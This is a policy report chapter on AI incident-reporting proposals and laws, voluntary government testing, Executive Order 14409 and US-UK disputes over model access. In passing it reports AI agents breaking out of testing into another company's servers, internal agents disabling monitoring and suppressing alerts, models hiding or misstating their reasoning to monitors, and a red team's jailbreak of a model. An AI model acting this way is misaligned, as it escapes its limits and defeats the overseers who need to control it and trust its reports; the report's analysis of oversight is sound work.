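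Voluntary testing may also suit companies because it helps them avoid stricter regulation. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, attributed the growing closeness between OpenAI, Anthropic and the institutes to an attempt to avoid strict American and British rules. Companies with this motive can still cooperate sincerely, and the repairs were useful whatever the companies hoped to gain. But they could become less willing to cooperate if regulation became less likely.

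An institute that depends on companies' willingness to cooperate has to be careful about criticising them in public. Irving told TIME that UK AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with developers and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". He did not rule out asking for model weights again, and pressing harder, if the institute built a team that could study them. Under the agreements in force in May 2026, companies could still refuse such a request.

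## Proposals and laws for reporting AI incidents, 2024 to 2026

A testing agreement covers only the models that a company submits, and only while testers have access to them. A government would not learn from it that the company's own staff had found a dangerous skill in another model, or that an agent had broken into somebody else's server during training. From 2024, researchers designed reporting schemes to fill this gap. By late 2026, the European Union and three American states had made some reports compulsory, although California's narrow definition of an incident excluded the best-known one of that year.

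*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine cases from safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices a designer must make: the scheme's purpose, who sends and receives reports, what kind of incident counts, how close to harm it must come, whether the law enforces reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. These choices affect each other. For example, a regulator can punish a company for not reporting, but people may tell a regulator less about their own mistakes.

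### Warnings about dangerous capabilities

Under some proposals, companies would report a model's capabilities before anyone has used them. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and civil society. They expected the reports to help developers manage their own risks and policymakers write more targeted rules. Two of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the idea had some support inside the industry.

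The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a mechanism for such warnings in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability is a skill that people could use for good or harm, such as finding flaws in software. The institute borrowed from a computer security practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to issue a fix. But a dangerous capability in an AI model may have no such fix, because the weakness is in other people's systems.

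Under the institute's scheme, a developer, government tester or outside researcher who discovers a danger reports it to a coordinator, which alerts the people who can reduce it. Suppose a developer notices that its new model can find flaws in the controllers that run water pumps. It tells the coordinator, a government office, which warns the cybersecurity agency and the controllers' manufacturer. They can then repair the flaws before the model is released. The institute wanted Congress to choose the coordinator and give legal clarity to those who report dangers.

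A warning like this is useful only until other developers' models gain the same skill. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's hacking abilities about a month after Anthropic announced the model. A coordinator that took several weeks to decide whom to tell would have used up most of that time.

Some companies included narrower reporting promises in their own policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, a tier of safeguards in its safety policy. Google DeepMind's promise applied if a model reached a "Critical Capability Level" and posed an unmitigated risk. Anthropic's promise would apply even if the company thought its safeguards worked, because it depends on the protection a model needs, whereas Google could decide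 that it had mitigated the risk and not notify the government.

### Reports about events

Other proposals cover incidents that have already happened. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. The mix is useful because a company can see its internal logs, but a member of the public may be the only person who sees the harm. After a significant incident, an independent agency would look for the root cause and recommend safety measures, much as air accident investigators do. CSET also suggested collecting some technical data automatically, which would make the government less dependent on what a company chose to write down.

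*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI in the same class as civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and argues for a legal duty to report threats to national security. Its regime would begin only after a company had deployed a model, a limit that looked reasonable in early 2025. It would therefore not have covered the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, in which models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's servers.

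The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2024 that Britain's technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of new harms from AI. It recommended a reporting process so that ministers would not have to learn of them from the news. In 2026, Britain still relied on voluntary disclosure.

More recent proposals emphasize near-misses. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting to near-misses and encouraging candid, early reports, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Companies are unlikely to report near-misses without an incentive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering them protection from liability, or "good faith" credits that a regulator would take into account later. It also recommends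 public support for independent incident databases, which officials could use to cross-check companies' reports.

### The companies' own agreement

Companies also set up a channel among themselves. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), the agreement covers three kinds of information:

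- vulnerabilities and flaws that could compromise an AI system's safety or security
- threats of unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

The institute found it unclear how companies used the agreement. There seems to be no public count of warnings, so outsiders can't tell whether members share regularly or mostly wait for others to share, as many members of cybersecurity groups did. Governments are not parties to the agreement and see only what a member decides to pass on. xAI, one of the five frontier developers, was not a member, so even perfect sharing would have left it out.

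In a brief of 12 May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that people confuse information sharing with incident reporting and design poor schemes as a result. The Forum's slides for a NIST workshop two days later, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), define sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions, meant to help everyone learn, and reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority about an incident that meets its criteria. The distinction is useful, but it also suits the Forum's members, because a company that treats a near-miss as a matter for sharing does not have to notify any authority.

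### What California requires

California was the first state to pass a law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) set out the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

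- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

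The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both limits run from discovery, so a company that takes three months to notice an incident still meets the 15-day deadline if it reports the incident on the fifteenth day after noticing it.

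The report can be very short. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, it covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company doesn't have to include logs or explain the cause. It may, but need not, file an amended report if it learns more.

Large developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also send Cal OES summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the state that it has chosen another reasonable schedule. This gives California regular information about unreleased models, which few voluntary arrangements provide. But the usefulness of each summary depends on the quality of an assessment that the company carries out itself.

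Companies get confidentiality in return. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who need to see them. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. The reporting section gives companies no immunity. McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements. The attorney general can receive a company's report and is also the only official who can enforce the act, a conflict that aviation reporting avoided because NASA, which collects the reports, is separate from the FAA.

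The law does not promise warnings or technical help to companies that report incidents. Each year from 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Companies could learn from the summary if it became public, but any warning in it might be a year old and too general to act on.

### When nobody has been hurt

Three of California's four triggers depend on harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains why this is a problem with stolen weights. A company may know that somebody has copied its model but never learn whether the thief caused the injury that makes the theft reportable, because any harm happens outside its systems.

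The paper recommends escalating an event before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. Stolen weights may well meet all three conditions. Under SB 53, every reporting trigger except the one for deception requires confirmed harm.

The deception trigger excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception, and it applies only if the increase in catastrophic risk is material. In October 2026 OpenAI published an account of internal agents that had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. That is close to what the trigger describes, but OpenAI would have to decide whether the risk had risen enough to require a report. Any report it filed would be confidential, so the public can't see how the company interpreted the law.

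The Hugging Face hack was the law's first prominent test. State officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these events triggered the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

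### New York, Illinois and Europe

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The original bill tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reports that the amended version instead adopts California's definition, which depends on harm. But New York gives companies much less time to report than California does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares American state laws with Chinese practice, puts the deadline at 72 hours and the penalty for repeat violations at up to $3 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

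Illinois has since enacted a third frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has two separate rules for reporting serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires their providers to report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but does not specify a number of days.

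The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets specific reporting deadlines that Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not. A company that signs it agrees to send a first report within 2 days of learning that an incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign.

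*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* finds that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The Code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches is therefore one of its more valuable additions.

Europe is unusual in setting both a reporting deadline and a penalty for missing it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions that do both. Two of them are Article 73 and Article 75(1a). The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, added Article 75(1a), which carries over the deadlines and fines of Article 73.

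The table compares the main duties with an American rule for listed companies that applies to some AI incidents.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Cal OES; for urgent cases, a suitable authority |
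| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system, usually after harm | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | National regulators |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office |
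| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it does | Investors and the public |

Almost nothing about what companies have filed is public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for confidential reports but gives no count of them. There seems to be no public count for Europe either. California's first summary may provide a number, but a low one could mean that few incidents occurred, that companies missed some, or that most events fell outside the definition.

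### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 also lets some employees report concerns without asking their company's lawyers, as the aviation scheme does. It prohibits retaliation against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must maintain an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

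Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify for the protection. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or a product engineer who sees a safeguard fail, might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report lawbreaking, but an alarming test result may not involve a violation of any law.

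Employees are also likely to know about near-misses that their company has no duty to report. If a government wants to hear about them, the wording of this definition may matter as much as the deadlines for companies.

### Attempts to change the laws

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Monitoring would also address the detection delay, because companies have to notice an incident before they can report it.

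The request was narrow. It described something very like the Hugging Face hack and would not obviously cover an agent that disabled monitoring or filed a false document. Companies also have commercial reasons to want such rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes a technology executive who thought smaller competitors might struggle with the cost of monitoring, which would protect OpenAI's lead. But requiring every company to report its failures would also remove the disadvantage of being the only one that does.

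California responded to the summer's incidents mainly through measures other than SB 53. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors, one of which sets up a public registry of the auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he issued that order later the same month, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024. Neither the laws nor the order changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

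Federal law could still override the states. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but in general only Congress can pre-empt them, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out. The same month, California's attorney general and 23 others opposed an inquiry in which the Federal Communications Commission suggested it might pre-empt such laws itself, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). GovTech has since described a draft federal bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years.

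If Congress did this without creating a federal duty to replace them, much of the compulsory reporting would disappear. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour as of September 2026. Companies had to disclose certain events, such as leaks of personal data, for other reasons. But a company that discovered alarming behaviour in a test, with no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors, might have no clear obligation to tell anyone. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

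Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then choose to follow that document instead. A developer that does so and fails to meet the federal standards violates California law, so a voluntary federal guide could become enforceable against a company that chose it. But the federal document doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state might enforce a standard without receiving the information.

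### Candour and accountability

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that the details other developers need to prevent a repeat of an incident are also those a plaintiff or prosecutor needs to show negligence. Hoefer lists them as what failed, when the company discovered it and what engineers knew at the time. A company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers write the report, and they may send only the "short and plain statement" that California requires.

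Supporters of a mandate reply that protection rewards companies for describing failures they should have prevented. They can also point to the history of voluntary reporting. Cal OES explains on its page that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail, and argues that only mandatory, standardised reports will give the government timely and accurate information. A mandate also makes failing to report an offence, which none of the promises made to the White House or in Seoul did.

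Each side has a point, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an incident would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits if it became known, and there is a 30% chance that it will come out even if the company doesn't report it. Silence has an expected cost of $15 million, while reporting costs the full $50 million. A $1 million fine for silence, which the company pays only if the incident comes out, adds $300,000 to the expected cost of silence. The fine would have to exceed about $117 million for reporting to be cheaper.

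A safe harbour that cancelled all liability would persuade this company to report, but would also remove its financial reason to prevent the incident. A narrower rule could stop anyone from using the report in court but still let people sue on other evidence. If people suing had a 30% chance of finding that evidence, the company would face the same expected cost of $15 million whether it reported or not, and a small fine for silence could be enough to make it report. In practice, a report may also show investigators where to look, so the two costs would not be quite equal. A mandate and limited protection therefore work better together than either does alone.

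In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents that SB 53 did not cover, almost seven months after the law took effect. The mandate had not stopped voluntary disclosure, which is some evidence against the fear that mandates reduce reporting to the legal minimum. However, these incidents involved other organisations or might have leaked, and nobody knows how many less visible ones the companies kept to themselves.

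Later events support the case for protection. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2 October). Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The complaint drew on OpenAI's own publications, including its account of the agents that disabled monitoring, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Lawyers at other AI companies could conclude that OpenAI had given the state evidence for the lawsuit by publishing these accounts.

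Yet a broad safe harbour could have prevented the suit. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. If that is true, few people would want OpenAI to escape responsibility because it had published a report. Bonta also said that the company had given too little detail about dozens of other incidents, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found, and that it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. It is too early to tell whether the suit has made OpenAI or its rivals more guarded.

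NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, drew attention to problems that neither a safe harbour nor a mandate on developers would solve. NIST lists evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent from a software firm that built it on a developer's model, and the agent deletes patient records. The hospital sees the harm, the software firm may have the logs, and the developer knows the model. A safe harbour won't produce a good report if each expects another to write it, and a developer required to report incidents can't report one it never hears about.

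The definitions that officials brought to the workshop also treated near-misses inconsistently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) counted an attack on an AI system as an incident if it "actually or imminently" put the system or its information at risk, but counted misuse or a malfunction only if it had caused harm. Records would therefore include the near-theft of a model but not a model's near-escape from its developer's control. NIST, the NSA and CISA recognised near-misses of the second kind in voluntary guidance they published that October.

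Several proposals point towards combining mandatory reports above a threshold with voluntary reports below it. Wei and Heim discuss this combination, and the American cybersecurity laws of 2015 and 2022 already work roughly this way. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says California must make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. A sensible threshold would include any break-in to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone got hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in to California. If an agent attempted the same thing but failed to leave its test environment, the report would belong in the voluntary channel, with legal protection so that the company could explain what had nearly gone wrong without supplying evidence for a lawsuit.

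## Classified testing and disputes over access in 2026

While states were making incident reporting a legal requirement, the federal government kept its own arrangements voluntary and moved them towards the security agencies. On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced testing agreements with three more developers, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited companies to show the government their strongest models before giving them to any outside partner. Ten days later, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and other developers had to consider whether cooperation offered any protection.

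### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, advises on the design of the process, but the order doesn't list it among those the director must consult on the decision. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered.

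Section 3(b) lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as banks or utilities that would use it to find flaws in their own software. It can also help officials choose those partners.

The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These cover most of what a company would worry about, but the order leaves the actual terms to a later framework, and section 5 creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate agreement or on trade secret law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling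 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results, and that collecting such details in federal systems could attract attackers.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The company can apparently release its model even if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or if the testers and the company disagree about a repair. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation for doing so.

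An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days. That is long enough for UK AISI's most thorough tier of testing, which takes several weeks, but it leaves little time to fix a fault and test again.

The promise in section 3(c) limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control of exports.

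### When the 30 days begin

The access period is measured back from the planned release date, so the company's release plans determine when the government first sees a model. The table shows how this would work for a model that finished training on 1 March.

| The company's plan | Earliest start of government access | Days the company has already had the model |
|---|---|---|
| Release to trusted partners on 1 April | 2 March | 1 |
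| Release to trusted partners on 1 June | 2 May | 62 |
| Release to trusted partners on 1 September | 2 August | 154 |
| Use by its own staff only | None | No limit |

These are the earliest dates. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still meet the terms. The NSA's decision on whether a model is covered doesn't start the period, so a developer could ask in March, hear that its model was covered, and give the government no access because it had no release planned.

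Counting from the release to trusted partners does give the government earlier access than counting from public release would. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners and withheld it from the public. Under the order, the government would have had access before those partners. This arrangement makes sense if the main danger is that customers will misuse a model, but it does not address a model that causes harm before anyone outside the company can use it, as OpenAI's internal models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

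*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Mills also reported that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

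If a company kept a model in-house for that reason, the model would have no release date and the 30 days would never begin. The framework is therefore least likely to give the government access to the models that their developers consider most dangerous.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and she did not report what governments knew about these models, so the companies may have shown some of them to officials under other agreements. Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that its responsibility starts in training. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies she quotes or describes, neither company offers governments access to internal models.

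Some people saw a middle course in which companies would keep their strongest models in-house but offer customers science or business products that used them. The order doesn't define "release", so it is unclear whether offering such a product would start the access period.

California has a stronger claim to this information than the federal government because SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. A federal framework that counted time from when a company's staff first used a model would close most of the gap, but the company would still have to agree to take part.

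### How CAISI lost its director and its publications

The order gave the NSA the leading role when the civilian testing office, CAISI, was already in trouble. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* partly attributes his removal to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. The next director resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

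In April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick also invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the office, according to an account that Reuters relayed in October. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

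Then, in June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal report that revealed the instruction. The pause was supposed to last while the government carried out the executive order, and CAISI could still test models and share results with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order had assigned a new group to do CAISI's existing work. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

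Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that published findings help outside researchers. He also noted that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. Other members of Congress were asking about the missing reports by August, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, still wasn't publishing its research.

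The halt applied to test results, so the public no longer learned what officials found when they tested a particular model. Officials continued to issue guidance for companies, including the voluntary advice on control incidents that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October.

The White House did not publish its framework for covered models either, although it announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that officials had not disclosed the document, the measures they would use or the date when companies would start. A White House official said that the work had met its deadline and that talks about the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Outsiders can't check whether the confidentiality terms are adequate or which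 companies have accepted them.

A White House official said October's plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and was meant to bring the office's leaders closer to where the administration made its AI decisions. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the office's work, and that its findings could be altered or muted to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money.

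The second view deserves some weight, because CAISI had little influence despite its formal independence. It appears to have tested Fable 5 days before the June order took the model offline, and its leader at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer found that the tests seemed to have little effect on the decision. The people who mattered were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and a few others with access to the president.

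But a developer can't rely on those relationships for long. Wiles left after coordinating AI policy for eight months, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that followed. A statute defining what the office does and who may see its results would probably reassure companies more than a new reporting line.

### How much of a test to keep secret

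Security is a good reason to classify some of this work. A realistic hacking test may use an unpatched software flaw, so publishing the test would reveal the flaw to attackers. Developers who could see the tasks could also train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. A detailed report might show a hostile government which model to steal.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to notice a mistake. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners, so a firm that officials rejected couldn't tell whether it had failed a test or lacked connections.

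The federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on money from the developers they assessed. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The added assessment would use up part of an access period that lasts at most 30 days.

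The security argument for secrecy is much stronger for the test tasks than for the results. UK AISI published Mythos Preview's scores in April without revealing the details of its methods. CAISI could have kept publishing something similar, perhaps only a date, the type of test and an overall score. A blanket halt to publication also hides findings that have no obvious use to an attacker, such as a comparison of American and Chinese models.

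### Britain's access to American models

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The companies could legally have refused. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test. UK AISI could still examine the model after launch, but it had lost the chance to find weaknesses that Anthropic could fix before release.

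The institute's work on Fable 5 is an example of what such a test can find. UK AISI helped to attack the model's safeguards before the launch on 9 June. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote that day that his staff had built a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access, and that it drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes also worked on tasks with several steps, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak.

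Transformer compared the two institutes using the companies' documents. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI may have reported problems in confidence, so the cards don't prove that it found nothing. If the comparison is roughly right, the US government was asking American companies to exclude the institute that found more vulnerabilities.

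A government can reasonably want to be the first to know what a model built in its country could do to its networks. The Seoul commitments also gave home governments special status. But if American agencies use the full 30 days and the company releases the model the next day, Britain gets no access before release. The American and British institutes avoided this problem in 2024 by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together.

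An earlier interruption came in June, before the September request. The June order against Fable and Mythos covered every foreign national, so it also shut out UK AISI, as thezvi complained at the time in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the story, which described the change as a softer attitude to international safety work. Neither the companies nor the White House had commented by then. British access now depends on the developer's consent and, in practice, the American government's, which officials can withdraw as informally as they restored it.

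### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Before that request, the administration had twice acted against Anthropic, which had worked with government testers for nearly two years. If Anthropic suffered because of information it had shared, every other developer has a reason to share less.

In the first dispute, over a contract, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful uses" and said that a private company could not dictate how the Pentagon used its tools in a national security emergency. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, S&P Global reported. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred its models from military use and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. No American business had received that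 label before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

In a preliminary ruling on 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin blocked these measures while the case continued, as Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes. The Pentagon had recorded the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Lin called this retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. At a later hearing, which Parloff covered for Lawfare, both sides asked for a final decision.

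On this evidence, the government punished Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising them in public. None of these accounts mentions a test result, a safety report or anything else the company had given CAISI. The same dispute could have arisen with a developer that had never shown the government a model.

Cooperation didn't protect Anthropic either. Lin noted that the Pentagon had praised the company as a partner and rigorously vetted it before the dispute became public, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

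### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second case is harder to judge, because this time Anthropic had given officials information that angered them.

One dispute concerned Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations use its Mythos models to find and fix flaws in their own software. In the spring of 2026, the company gave the government a list of 111 more organisations it wanted to admit, and officials approved the list. Anthropic then told them that about 50 others also had access. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

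*U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* (Asia Business Daily), which also draws on the Post, reports that Anthropic took several days to name the extra organisations. The administration began reviewing export controls during that delay and learned about the telecoms company afterwards. The White House says it then threatened Anthropic with controls. A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had cut off the telecoms company without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan add that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

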